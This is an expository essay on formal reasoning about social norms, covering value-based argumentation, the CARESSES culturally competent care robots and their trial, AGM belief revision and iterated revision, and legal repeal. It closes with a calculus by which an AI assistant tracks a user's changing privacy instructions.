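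Giving each argument a single value is also restrictive, because taking off one's shoes can both show respect and keep a carpet clean. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* generalises the framework to allow several values for each argument. It is also difficult to decide what the values are. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 articles and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. Others adopt the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition and benevolence. Many of those articles use only part of the list, although Schwartz's theory is partly about how the ten values support and oppose one another.

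Still, knowing the value behind a norm can help in cases that nobody foresaw. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, argue that artificial agents should be able to break a norm when following it would defeat its purpose. If Ruth's rule exists to keep the carpet clean, and a guest's socks are muddier than his shoes, he should probably keep the shoes on. Nothing in Ruth's context would lead a program to this conclusion.

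### Belonging to two cultures

Suppose Ruth's and Carl's rules are the customs of two communities, and Maya, who has a parent from each, is having guests for the first time. If her context inherits from both communities, it contains two conflicting defaults. Specificity can't decide between them, because neither community is a subgroup of the other. As in the Nixon diamond, a credulous reasoner can follow either custom, while a sceptical one draws no conclusion about which to follow.

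Contexts work better if Maya switches between cultures, as many people do. She takes off her shoes at her mother's parents' house and keeps them on at her father's parents'. The rule to follow the norms of the house covers both visits but not her own home, which belongs to both cultures.

The value-based framework can represent her in three ways. If she ranks cleanliness above ease, or the reverse, she gets a verdict. If she ranks neither above the other, both attacks succeed, because Bench-Capon lets an attack succeed when the audience has no preference. There are then two preferred extensions again, which accurately describes someone who is torn and at least identifies the choice she has to make. Or her ranking may depend on who is visiting, in which case she is a different audience on different evenings, and something outside the framework has to determine which audience applies.

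None of these possibilities includes a compromise, such as wearing shoes in the kitchen but not in the living room. If Maya adopts one, someone has to enter it as a new norm of her own that takes priority over both norms she grew up with. The method can easily represent a person with two cultures once she has settled the conflict herself, but until then it can only report the conflict.

Members of one community also disagree with each other. The community's context either contains the shoe rule or doesn't, so a dissenting member needs a subcontext, and with enough dissent each person needs one. The value-based framework already allows for such disagreement, since each member can be a separate audience. But then the community has no verdict of its own, except on arguments that all its members accept. To say that the community has a norm, we need to decide how much agreement is enough.

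*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, uses separate methods for individuals and populations. For an individual, Olson uses a defeasible calculus to infer which norms the person believes in from their statements, and to resolve conflicts between those statements. For a population, Olson combines the members' statements using the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, which allows a piece of evidence to support a group of possibilities without favouring any one of them. For example, "people here don't usually wear shoes inside" might mean that shoes are forbidden or only that they are unusual, and the theory can represent the remark without choosing between these meanings. The method also accounts for how reliable the speakers are. This division seems right, because two people who disagree may each be consistent, while one person's conflicting statements need to be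 reconciled.

### When the person differs from the group

A rule about a group can serve as a default for its members until we learn more about them. Suppose people from Ruth's community normally want visitors to take off their shoes, but Nadia, who belongs to that community, doesn't mind if visitors keep them on. In rational closure, what we know about Nadia takes priority over the group rule, because "Nadia, who is from Ruth's community" describes a narrower class than "people from Ruth's community".

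It is less clear what to conclude about Nadia's other customs. Rational closure would also drop the community's other defaults for her, just as it dropped the default that Ben should greet Ruth. That was a defect in Ben's case, but it may be an advantage with cultural defaults. Someone who departs from one custom of her community may well depart from others, and it seems better to ask her than to keep assuming she follows them.

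Bruno and colleagues faced these questions when they designed robots for CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and Japan to develop culturally competent robots for older people. Bruno and Sgorbissa (2018) write that the right behaviour depends on the person's cultural identity, and that developers of assistive robots had almost entirely neglected this. *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with three layers of knowledge. The general layer contains the concepts the robot needs, such as greetings and prayer. The cultural layer contains information and statistics about national groups, and the personal layer contains what the robot knows about the individual.

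The layers form an ontology, a structured description of concepts and the relations between them. According to *Culture-Aware Cloud Services for Autonomous* (2020), it uses a description logic, a kind of logic designed for defining classes and their members. Standard description logics are monotonic, so a fact about one person can't cancel a general statement about her culture. The priority has to come from the program, which uses personal knowledge if it has any and otherwise falls back on cultural knowledge. We could write a similar policy as an answer set program, where P is a person, T a topic of conversation and C a culture:

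```
suggest(P,T) :- said_yes(P,T).
suggest(P,T) :- culture(P,C), usual(C,T), not said_no(P,T).
```

The robot suggests whatever is usual in the person's culture until the person says no. Someone with two cultures would get suggestions from both. This works for topics of conversation, which don't conflict, but it would not work for choosing between first names and formal ones.

CARESSES used a Bayesian network, which is a graph of probabilities that depend on one another, to update the robot's estimates about related concepts with each new piece of personal information. For example, if an English resident says he likes sumo wrestling, the network raises the probability that he would enjoy other aspects of Japanese culture. A default is either blocked or not, so it can't represent this kind of partial evidence. The network also suits people with mixed tastes, since it doesn't have to assign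 them to one culture for every topic.

### Whether this avoids stereotyping

Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that a robot relying only on cultural knowledge would have a stereotyped picture of people, and might assume that all British women have tea at five. But a robot without any such knowledge would need a long and tedious set-up. They therefore treat cultural knowledge as a source of educated guesses, which the robot asks the person to confirm.

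This answers the objection that the robot ignores evidence about the individual, but not the objection that it treats people according to their group before it has any such evidence. In one of the project's scripts, the robot sees that a Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste. If the inference is wrong, so is everything that follows from it, until she objects. Specificity can then override the conclusion about her, but it doesn't correct the robot's method of classifying her or its generalisation about Indians. Some of the residents the robot is meant for are too polite or too unwell to object, and they would benefit least from specificity.

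Asking first avoids some of this, and whether it is worth the trouble depends on how serious a mistake would be. A wrong guess about music wastes a minute. In the same script, the robot calls Mrs Chakrabarti by her first name, which is offensive to an older person in India, and has to apologise. A cultural default would have prevented the offence, so leaving culture out can also cause harm.

Chiang, Bruno and colleagues built a related system that recognises what people are doing at home, using information about where and when people in different cultures usually do things. They say its probabilistic approach avoids stereotyped representations, which seems too strong. A probability of 80 per cent allows for the one person in five who is different, but a robot that always acts on the most probable guess will still treat all five alike until it learns more about them.

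### The trial in care homes

In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) tested the robots in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified primarily as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Each resident had one primary culture, so the trial did not test how the robots would deal with someone like Maya.

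Twelve residents received a Pepper robot with the full system, which had information about their culture from the start. Eleven received a control version with a smaller, generic store of knowledge. This version might bow to an English resident and ask about Bollywood films. In the second week, both versions adapted to the resident's answers, but the control version didn't extend what it learned to related topics. Both groups could use their robot for up to 18 hours over two weeks. The other ten residents received only their usual care.

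The clearest result concerned emotional wellbeing, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Group | Residents | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cultural system | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Control robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The full system differed significantly from usual care (p = 0.019), as did having either robot (p = 0.031). Much of the difference came from the 15-point fall among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. Chance is also a possible explanation, because this was the only one of the twelve outcomes compared that reached significance. Loneliness did not change significantly in any group.

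Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) reported a "significant improvement" in the mental health of residents who used the culturally competent robot. The improvement was significant only in comparison with usual care, not within that group alone.

The trial found no significant advantage for the full system over the control robot, which is the comparison that tests whether cultural knowledge helped. After two weeks, residents rated the full system's cultural competence at 22.4 out of 28 and the control robot's at 21.3. For overall mental health, the article's text reports a near-significant difference between the robots (p = 0.065), but a table gives the same figures for the comparison with usual care, so one of the two labels must be wrong. Only 23 residents used a robot, so the trial could easily have missed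 a real benefit. The results provide some evidence that a robot's company is good for older people, but very little that the robot has to know their culture.

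## Revising beliefs about what the norms are

Iris has just moved to the town where Ruth and Carl live. She believes three things about shoes there:

- *house*: Guests in Carl's home ought to take off their shoes.
- *typical*: Carl's household is typical of the town, so his guests ought to take off their shoes if and only if guests in the town generally ought to.
- *town*: Guests in the town generally ought to take off their shoes.

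Carl then tells Iris that guests in his home keep their shoes on and always have. His norm has not changed, so Iris was wrong about it. She has to give up *house*, but *typical* and *town* together imply it, so she also has to give up at least one of those. If she gives up *typical*, she will think Carl's household is unusual. If she gives up *town*, she may keep her shoes on in Ruth's home.

*Belief revision* is the study of how to make such changes while staying consistent. Its main theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM grew partly out of earlier work on changes in legal codes, where a legislator changes the norms themselves.

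### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents Iris's beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains everything that follows from its own members. Nobody actually believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what a person is committed to believing. There are three ways to change it:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. It is defined as Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn again means "everything that follows from".
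- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes enough other beliefs to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept ¬house, Iris therefore first removes *house* and then adds ¬house. The difficult step is the removal. AGM does not prescribe one way to do it, but sets out conditions, or *postulates*, that any rational method should meet. Contraction has six basic ones:

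| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | The unwanted belief goes. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | No new beliefs appear. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Removing what we do not believe changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Wording makes no difference. |
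| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Putting p back restores all the original beliefs. |

Revision has six basic postulates and two supplementary ones:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | We accept the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | We add no more than expansion would. |
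| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p fits our beliefs, we just add it. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only a contradictory report can make us contradict ourselves. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Wording makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Accepting p and q together gives no more than accepting p and then adding q. |
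| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits what we believe after accepting p, it gives no less either. |

Success is the most controversial postulate for revision. It is reasonable when Carl describes his own rule, but it would also require Iris to believe a child who tells her that guests must hop through the hallway. Makinson's *screened revision* instead has her reject any report that contradicts certain protected core beliefs. *Selective revision* lets her accept part of a report and reject the rest.

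### Which other belief has to go

Alchourrón and his colleagues built contractions from the largest parts of K that do not imply the unwanted belief. If we consider only Iris's beliefs about shoes, there are two such parts, one consisting of *town* and its consequences and the other of *typical* and its consequences. A selection function picks the best part, or both if they are equally good, and the contraction keeps what the selected parts have in common.

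There are then three possible results after she adds ¬house:

1. If she selects the part with *town*, she believes that the town has a shoes-off norm and that Carl's household is not typical.
2. If she selects the part with *typical*, she concludes that the town has no shoes-off norm either.
3. If she selects both, she keeps neither belief and has no view about the town.

All three satisfy the postulates, so we can't choose between them by logic alone. The postulates even allow an agent to discard every other belief whenever new information contradicts an old one, so Iris could give up her belief about her own address when she learns about Carl's hallway.

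Peter Gärdenfors proposed choosing by *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. We give up the less entrenched beliefs first. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", and p < q for "p is less entrenched than q". The ordering has to satisfy five conditions:

- *Transitivity*: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- *Dominance*: if p logically implies q, then p ≤ q. We can't give up q and keep p.
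- *Conjunctiveness*: p ≤ (p ∧ q) or q ≤ (p ∧ q). To give up "p and q", we have to give up at least one of them.
- *Minimality*: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ordering.
- *Maximality*: only logical truths are at the top.

When we remove p, a belief q stays if p < (p ∨ q). If p is a logical truth, nothing is removed. So Iris keeps *town* if house < (house ∨ town), and keeps *typical* if house < (house ∨ typical). Because *town* and *typical* together imply *house*, the conjunction of these two disjunctions is equivalent to *house*. By conjunctiveness, at least one disjunction is no more entrenched than *house*, so she can't keep both beliefs. The conditions also imply that if *town* is more entrenched than *typical*, she keeps *town* and gives up *typical*. If the two disjunctions are equally entrenched, she gives up both beliefs.

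Gärdenfors proposed ordering beliefs by explanatory power, so that laws of nature, for example, are protected over single facts. This suggests that Iris should keep *town*, which explains what she has seen in other hallways. But Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, complain that AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain such orderings from users, data or experts. The conditions also make the strong assumption that Iris can compare any two of her beliefs.

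Protecting general beliefs carries a particular risk with norms. If the general belief *town* always outranks the belief that a given household is typical, Iris can visit twenty homes where guests keep their shoes on and dismiss each one as unusual. To prevent this, the ordering must change as contrary cases accumulate.

### Giving up a belief and getting it back

Recovery is the most debated AGM postulate. It seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there. But suppose we read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then learn that the book is a novel. We stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells us that she did have a child. Recovery then requires us to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although our only evidence for this was the novel.

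This happens because a belief set contains too much. When we believed that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, our belief set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". Recovery requires us to keep that conditional when we give up the belief that she had a child. Iris would have the same problem if she had taken Carl's rules from a guidebook to the wrong town. Once she had stopped believing that Carl had any of those rules, hearing that he has at least one would bring all of them back.

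One solution is to use a *belief base*, which leaves out beliefs that someone holds only because they follow from others. In the Cleopatra example, the base contains "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so we must remove both to give up that belief, and no conditional remains in the base. When we then add "she had a child", we get only that belief and its consequences.

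A belief base can also settle Iris's choice without a separate ordering. Suppose she learned about Carl's home and about the town from different people, so that her base contains *house* and *town*, and *typical* merely follows from them. Her brother Leo heard only about Carl's home, assumed that it was typical and inferred the claim about the town, so his base contains *house* and *typical*. They have the same belief set, but when Carl corrects them, Iris keeps *town* and Leo gives it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with two people who hold the same beliefs about a vote on steel subsidies for different reasons. But if Iris's base also contains *typical*, she again has to choose between it and *town*.

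Bases seem to suit norms better than belief sets do, since it matters whether we know a norm from its holders or only inferred it from a stereotype. But bases depend on how people divide up their beliefs, as the lexicographic closure depended on how Ruth divided up her rules. Belief sets avoid that problem, but removing recovery from them causes others. *Severe withdrawal*, for example, removes recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under severe withdrawal, there is at least one of these beliefs that she can't give up without losing the other. The encyclopedia describes finding a plausible way to contract belief sets without recovery as an open problem.

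### Revision and non-monotonic inference

We can also picture revision by ranking possible situations, as Adam Grove showed in 1988. The situations that fit all of Iris's beliefs are the most plausible, and the others lie at increasing distances. To revise by p, she moves to the most plausible situations in which p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. This is how ranked models worked for default rules. Makinson and Gärdenfors set out the connection at the end of the 1980s:

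p |~ q if and only if q ∈ K * p

"If p, normally q" holds for Iris exactly when she would believe q after revising her beliefs by p. For example, if she would still believe *town* after learning ¬house, then ¬house |~ town.

*Belief revision and rational inference* (Freund and Lehmann 2002, written in 1994) shows how the AGM postulates turn into rules for |~. Success gives reflexivity, because we expect what we have just accepted. Extensionality gives left logical equivalence, and closure gives right weakening and And. Superexpansion means that if a ∧ b |~ c, then a |~ (b → c), from which the rule Or follows. Subexpansion gives rational monotony. Conversely, any relation that obeys the seven rules, and under which only a contradiction yields a contradiction, comes from some belief set and some AGM revision.

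This explains why both theories need an ordering that classical logic does not supply. It also means that objections to one theory apply to the other. Stalnaker's example of the three composers is as much a problem for subexpansion as for rational monotony, so anyone who rejects rational monotony should also reject subexpansion.

But revision depends on both K and p, whereas |~ involves only p. Each AGM postulate compares revisions of the same K, so none constrains how Iris's revisions relate to those of someone with different beliefs. Freund and Lehmann obtain a one-to-one match only by adding the postulate that when p contradicts K, the result of the revision depends only on p. Iris and a stranger who disagreed about everything else would then hold identical beliefs after Carl corrected them both, provided they revised in the same way.

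Freund and Lehmann defend this with an example about the weather. Suppose we believe that it is raining in both Paris and Orléans, and then learn that the sky over Paris is cloudless. If we also hold the default that a cloudless sky in Paris normally means no rain in Orléans, we should trust the default over the old belief about Orléans. This is sensible for beliefs that the default bears on, but less so for beliefs unrelated to the new information. They concede that their formal arguments will not entirely remove a reader's first negative reaction.

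In Freund and Lehmann's account, the agent also never revises its defaults. They argue that defaults are usually much more stable than beliefs, and they leave changes in defaults to a slower process that they do not describe. This omits much of the problem for norms. When Iris learns that people in leg braces are exempt from Ruth's rule, she needs to change a default, not just a belief about one house.

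Putting the defaults into K and revising them along with everything else raises a problem about conditionals. On the *Ramsey test*, K contains "if p were the case, q would be" exactly when q is in K * p. Giving up a belief can then create new ones. If I stop believing that the man in the next hotel room is totally deaf, I start to believe that practising the trumpet at midnight would wake him. This violates inclusion, the postulate that contraction adds no beliefs. Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the Ramsey test is incompatible with a set of plausible postulates for revision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no generally accepted AGM-style method for conditional or modal sentences. This gap is serious for norms with exceptions, which are usually both conditional and about what ought to be the case. The example about Iris avoids the problem by treating each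 norm as a single unanalysed sentence.

### When the order of two reports matters

Iris will hear more than one report about her neighbours, so she needs to know how to revise again after the first revision. The basic theory specifies what she believes after one report but not how her ordering changes. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates:

- DP1: if q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. A later report that includes the earlier one makes it redundant.
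- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q. A later report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
- DP3: if p is in K * q, then p is in (K * p) * q. Hearing p first does not stop us from believing p after q.
- DP4: if ¬p is not in K * q, then ¬p is not in (K * p) * q. Hearing p first does not make us reject p after q.

A report that p may move the p-situations as a group relative to the others, but it does not change the order within either group.

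Suppose Iris believes that Carl grew up in the town and has no view on whether his guests ought to bring a gift. On Monday, a neighbour tells her that they ought to. On Tuesday, she learns that Carl grew up abroad. Neither report is evidence against the other, so she should end up believing both.

Under *natural revision*, she does not. *Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Souza and Moreira, 2019) defines this as a method that moves to the front only the most plausible situations that fit the report and leaves the order of all the others unchanged. Monday's report moves the situation in which Carl grew up in the town and expects a gift to the front. Among the situations in which he grew up abroad, expecting a gift and not expecting one are still equally plausible. When Tuesday's report leads Iris to believe that he grew up abroad, she no longer has a view about whether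 he expects a gift.

If the reports arrive in the opposite order, she believes both. She first moves to the situations in which Carl grew up abroad, and when she then hears about the gifts, she keeps only the one in which he expects them.

Natural revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, although Darwiche and Pearl argued against it. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2011) extend those arguments and accept a smaller class of methods that keep the agent from completely ignoring the report before last. Iris would keep her belief about the gift if Monday's report had also made gifts more plausible among the situations in which Carl grew up abroad.

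When two reports contradict each other, the success postulate requires accepting the later one, so the order of the reports always affects the result. This is hard to defend for a norm that has not changed. If two equally reliable neighbours disagree about gifts, Iris's conclusion should not depend on which of them she met first.

DP2 also conflicts with the original AGM postulates, as Freund and Lehmann proved. Suppose the first report is a contradiction and the second is a logical truth. By success and closure, Iris believes every sentence after the first report, whatever she believed before. DP2 applies to the second report because a logical truth implies the negation of a contradiction. Revising a consistent belief set by a logical truth leaves it unchanged, so if her original beliefs were consistent, DP2 requires her to return to them. But everyone who accepts the contradiction has the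 same belief set, and revising it by the same sentence must give the same result, so two people who began with different consistent beliefs can't both return to them as DP2 requires.

Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids the conflict by revising an *epistemic state*, which includes the ordering as well as the beliefs. Two people can then believe the same things and respond differently to the same report. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* also revises epistemic states, and connects DP2 with recovery. DP2 and recovery are similar because both let us undo a change of mind completely.

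Aravanis, Peppas and Williams prove in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates conflict with Rohit Parikh's principle of relevance, under which new information should not change beliefs unrelated to it. They conclude that iterated revision still has no fully satisfactory solution within classical AGM.

### Being wrong and being out of date

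So far, Carl's norm has stayed the same while Iris's beliefs about it changed. If Carl had changed the norm itself that morning, Iris would have had to reason differently. *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) distinguishes *revision*, in which we learn more about an unchanged world, from *update*, in which we learn that the world has changed.

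Suppose Iris remembers that guests keep their shoes on in exactly one of two homes, Ruth's and Carl's, but has forgotten which. She then hears that guests keep their shoes on at Carl's. If Carl is describing the rule he has always had, she can conclude that guests take their shoes off at Ruth's. But if he decided this morning that guests should keep their shoes on, whatever his rule was before, she learns nothing about Ruth's home.

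The difference lies in what happens to each situation that she thought possible:

| Where guests kept their shoes on | After revision | After update |
|---|---|---|
| only at Carl's | still possible | no change needed |
| only at Ruth's | ruled out | becomes "in both homes" |

Revision discards the situations that don't fit the report, while update keeps every situation and changes each one just enough to make the report true. The report is consistent with everything Iris believed, so by vacuity she should simply add it, and the conclusion about Ruth's home follows. Update therefore cannot satisfy vacuity.

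Attaching dates to sentences makes the distinction explicit. Iris's original belief is that on Monday, guests kept their shoes on in exactly one of the homes. The new report settles what happened at Ruth's if it is also about Monday, but not if it is about Tuesday.

Researchers agree less about how update should work. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi compared ten proposed update operations and found that most violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. The formal difference between revision and update may also be smaller than the example suggests. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (2023) reduces it to two properties, both of which revision has in a stronger form.

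A harder problem for a program that keeps track of norms is telling whether new information corrects its beliefs about a norm or reports that the norm has changed. "Guests keep their shoes on at Carl's" could be either, and the difference affects how the program should judge past actions and what people owe now. Suppose the program believed that Carl's guests had to take off their shoes, and it has a record of a guest who wore shoes in Carl's living room last week. If the program was wrong about the rule, the guest did nothing wrong. If Carl has changed the rule since then, the guest violated the old one and may still owe him an apology.

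## When the norms themselves change

Suppose Carl really did change his rule this week. Whether last week's guest still owes him an apology depends on whether he dropped the rule only for the future or decided that it should never have counted against anybody. Neither revision nor update lets him choose between these. Revision treats the old belief as a mistake, and update leaves the past as it was. But Carl's old rule could not have been mistaken in that sense, because rules are not true or false.

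### Deleting a norm or adding an exception

*Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) studies *derogation*, in which an authority removes a norm from a code. This is harder when the norm only follows from others. Suppose Ruth's rules are that guests take off their shoes and that children who come to play count as guests. If she now wants to let the children keep their shoes on, she has no rule about children's shoes to delete, so she has to drop one of the two rules she has. Alchourrón and Makinson use a ranking of the regulations to choose between them, in an early form of the contraction that AGM later applied to beliefs. If the shoe rule ranks higher, Ruth drops the rule that children count as guests.

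Deleting either rule removes too much. If children no longer count as guests, for example, they need not greet Ruth either. She would more likely keep both rules and add that children are exempt. Lawyers also call this derogation. In *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo give the example of a regional norm that conflicts with a national one and works as an exception to it. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding an exemption cannot remove a conclusion that the existing rules already imply.

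*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) would call Ruth's change a relaxation, since the new set of norms is less restrictive than the old one. A change to a stricter set is a strengthening. Raising the penalty for a violation is neither, though it also changes what people do.

### Why contraction does not fit rules

Governatori and Rotolo tried to apply AGM contraction to norms written in defeasible logic. Their first method takes everything that follows from the rules and the facts of a case, removes the unwanted conclusion, and writes a new set of rules that yields exactly the rest. This satisfies all the AGM postulates, but the results can be absurd. Suppose people with a high income pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. If we remove the claim about Nino's income to correct the evidence in that case, the conclusion about the top rate remains. The new code then consists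 of one unconditional rule that the top rate applies, so everyone pays it, whatever they earn.

A second method only adds rules. To stop a conclusion, we add a defeater against it that no other rule outranks. The old rules stay in place, so we can still see which rule has which effect. But this method violates inclusion, the postulate that contraction adds no new conclusions. If Ruth uses it to withdraw the exemption for leg braces, Ben now has to take off his shoes. Governatori and Rotolo accept this, because the same thing happens in any sceptical non-monotonic logic.

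### Repeals that reach into the past

Neither method represents the date a norm stops applying. Lawyers distinguish *annulment*, which cancels a norm and its past effects, from *abrogation*, which removes the norm but leaves at least some of its past effects in place.

In Governatori and Rotolo's example, a norm in force in 2006 classifies anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another gives needy people the right to a free council house. In 2007, the legislature removes the first norm. It also adds two new ones, which lower the limit to 3,000 euros and make needy people eligible for medical aid. For a woman who earns 4,000 euros in both years, the results are:

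| | After annulment | After abrogation |
|---|---|---|
| Needy in 2006 | no | yes |
| Right to the house in 2007 | no | yes, as jurists may argue |
| Needy in 2007 | no | no |
| Medical aid in 2007 | no | no |

After abrogation, she may keep the house, but her status as needy must not continue into 2007, or she would receive medical aid meant for poorer people. Since only one of these effects of the old norm remains, a program can't handle abrogation by keeping or deleting everything it derived from that norm.

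Abrogation can also be retroactive. A court may suspend a trial because the norm that would decide the case seems to infringe a fundamental right. If the constitutional court then strikes down the norm, its decision is supposed to apply to the events on trial, even though they happened earlier.

Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in the second part of the same work, extended defeasible logic with time to represent both kinds of repeal. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, says the model needs two timelines. One runs inside each version of the law, and the other tracks how one version replaces another. After an annulment, the woman was not needy in 2006 under the 2007 version, but she still was under the 2006 version. A program needs both versions to explain why the official who gave her the house did nothing wrong. Rotolo also softened the earlier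 verdict on belief revision, arguing that methods for belief bases can, under certain restrictions, capture some significant aspects of these repeals.

If Carl abrogates his rule in the ordinary way, last week's guest still owes him an apology, but if he annuls it, the guest does not.

### Karli's changing instructions

People at home usually change a norm without announcing that they are repealing it. They say something new that conflicts with what they said before, and expect others to work out the consequences. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) develops a calculus for norms that change in this way. In its example, a woman called Karli tells an AI assistant not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking. After she has children, she says it must share her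 health conditions with them.

The program stores each statement as a *norm frame*, in a separate context for Karli. The frame for her second statement contains:

- a context: someone is Karli's husband
- a behaviour: the assistant reveals Karli's prescriptions to him
- an evaluation: optional (the alternatives are obligatory and impermissible)

It also has a time stamp. The program keeps these statements separate from Karli's beliefs, which it has to infer. If she says "do not share my medical records", the program infers that she does not want her mother to know her prescriptions, but she may not have thought to mention her mother.

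Two norms can conflict in three ways where their contexts overlap. In a *direct* conflict, they evaluate the same behaviour differently. In an *indirect* conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other. For example, telling a patient's husband about her prescriptions is a special case of sharing her medical records. In an *intersecting* conflict, the behaviours overlap but neither includes the other. "You may share my medical records" and "do not upset my husband" conflict this way when sharing a record would upset him.

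To detect these relations, the program takes an arbitrary case of one behaviour and tries to prove that it is also a case of the other. Olson's example is telling someone that Karli has dementia. The program's background knowledge includes the fact that this is a way of sharing her medical records, so a norm about her records covers it. Without that fact, the program would not detect the conflict.

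The program uses norms only to check plans it has already formed. The norm "You must share my health conditions with my children" therefore does not cause the program to contact the children, but permits it to share the conditions if they ask. The calculus thus treats both obligatory and optional behaviours as permissions.

It also needs an assumption about behaviours that Karli has never mentioned. *Prohibitive closure* treats them as impermissible, and *permissive closure* treats them as permissible, as in weak permission. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

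### The rule and its two exceptions

Under prohibitive closure, a behaviour is permissible in a situation if Karli has stated a permission that applies in that situation and covers the behaviour. There are two exceptions, which both concern prohibitions that apply in the same situation:

1. Karli later stated a prohibition at least as broad as the permission.
2. At any time, Karli stated a prohibition that covers the behaviour in question but is not at least as broad as the permission.

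A permission can therefore override only a prohibition that is at least as broad and came first. (The printed definition of "subsume", the paper's term for being at least as broad, has the relation backwards, but the proofs use it correctly.)

Olson and colleagues prove four theorems about the rule and illustrate each with Karli's instructions:

| Karli's statements | Does the order matter? | Result |
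|---|---|---|
| Do not share my medical records; later, you may tell my husband my prescriptions | yes | The assistant may tell him her prescriptions but nothing else. |
| You must share my health conditions with my children; later, do not share my medical records | yes | The assistant may not tell even the children. |
| You may share my medical records; do not tell my husband my prescriptions | no | The assistant may share her records, but not her prescriptions with him. |
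| You may share my medical records; do not upset my husband | no | The assistant may share her records unless doing so upsets him. |

The first theorem also holds if Karli never stated the prohibition and it comes only from prohibitive closure.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) works through the third pair of statements. When Karli's daughter asks about her health records, the program proves that answering would be a case of sharing medical records. It finds no prohibition that covers telling the daughter, so it answers. When the husband asks whether Karli takes a certain medicine, answering would be a case of both sharing her records and telling him about her prescriptions, so the second exception applies and the program refuses.

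In the original story, the prohibition came first and both permissions are narrower, so they stand. Suppose Karli, annoyed by a call from an insurer, repeats "do not share my medical records". The program creates a new frame with a new time stamp. By the first exception, the new frame cancels the permissions for her husband and her children, although she may only have meant to restate the original instruction.

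Permissive closure has a mirror-image rule, under which a prohibition holds unless Karli later states a permission that is no broader. The code for this exception in Olson's dissertation omits a condition. It checks that the permission falls under the prohibition, but not that the behaviour in question falls under the permission. "You may tell my husband my prescriptions" would lift the whole ban on sharing her records, and the program could disclose her diagnosis to a journalist. Adding the missing condition fixes this.

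### A later ban against an earlier permission

In the second row of the table, a broad prohibition cancels a narrower permission because the prohibition came later. Lawyers usually let the more specific norm prevail instead, a principle they call *lex specialis*. Under a related traditional maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one.

Cancelling the permission makes sense for privacy. If the assistant wrongly refuses to tell Karli's children something, they can ask her and she can correct it, whereas nobody can take back a disclosure. (Even here, a refusal can do harm, for example if a doctor urgently needs to know about a condition that runs in the family.)

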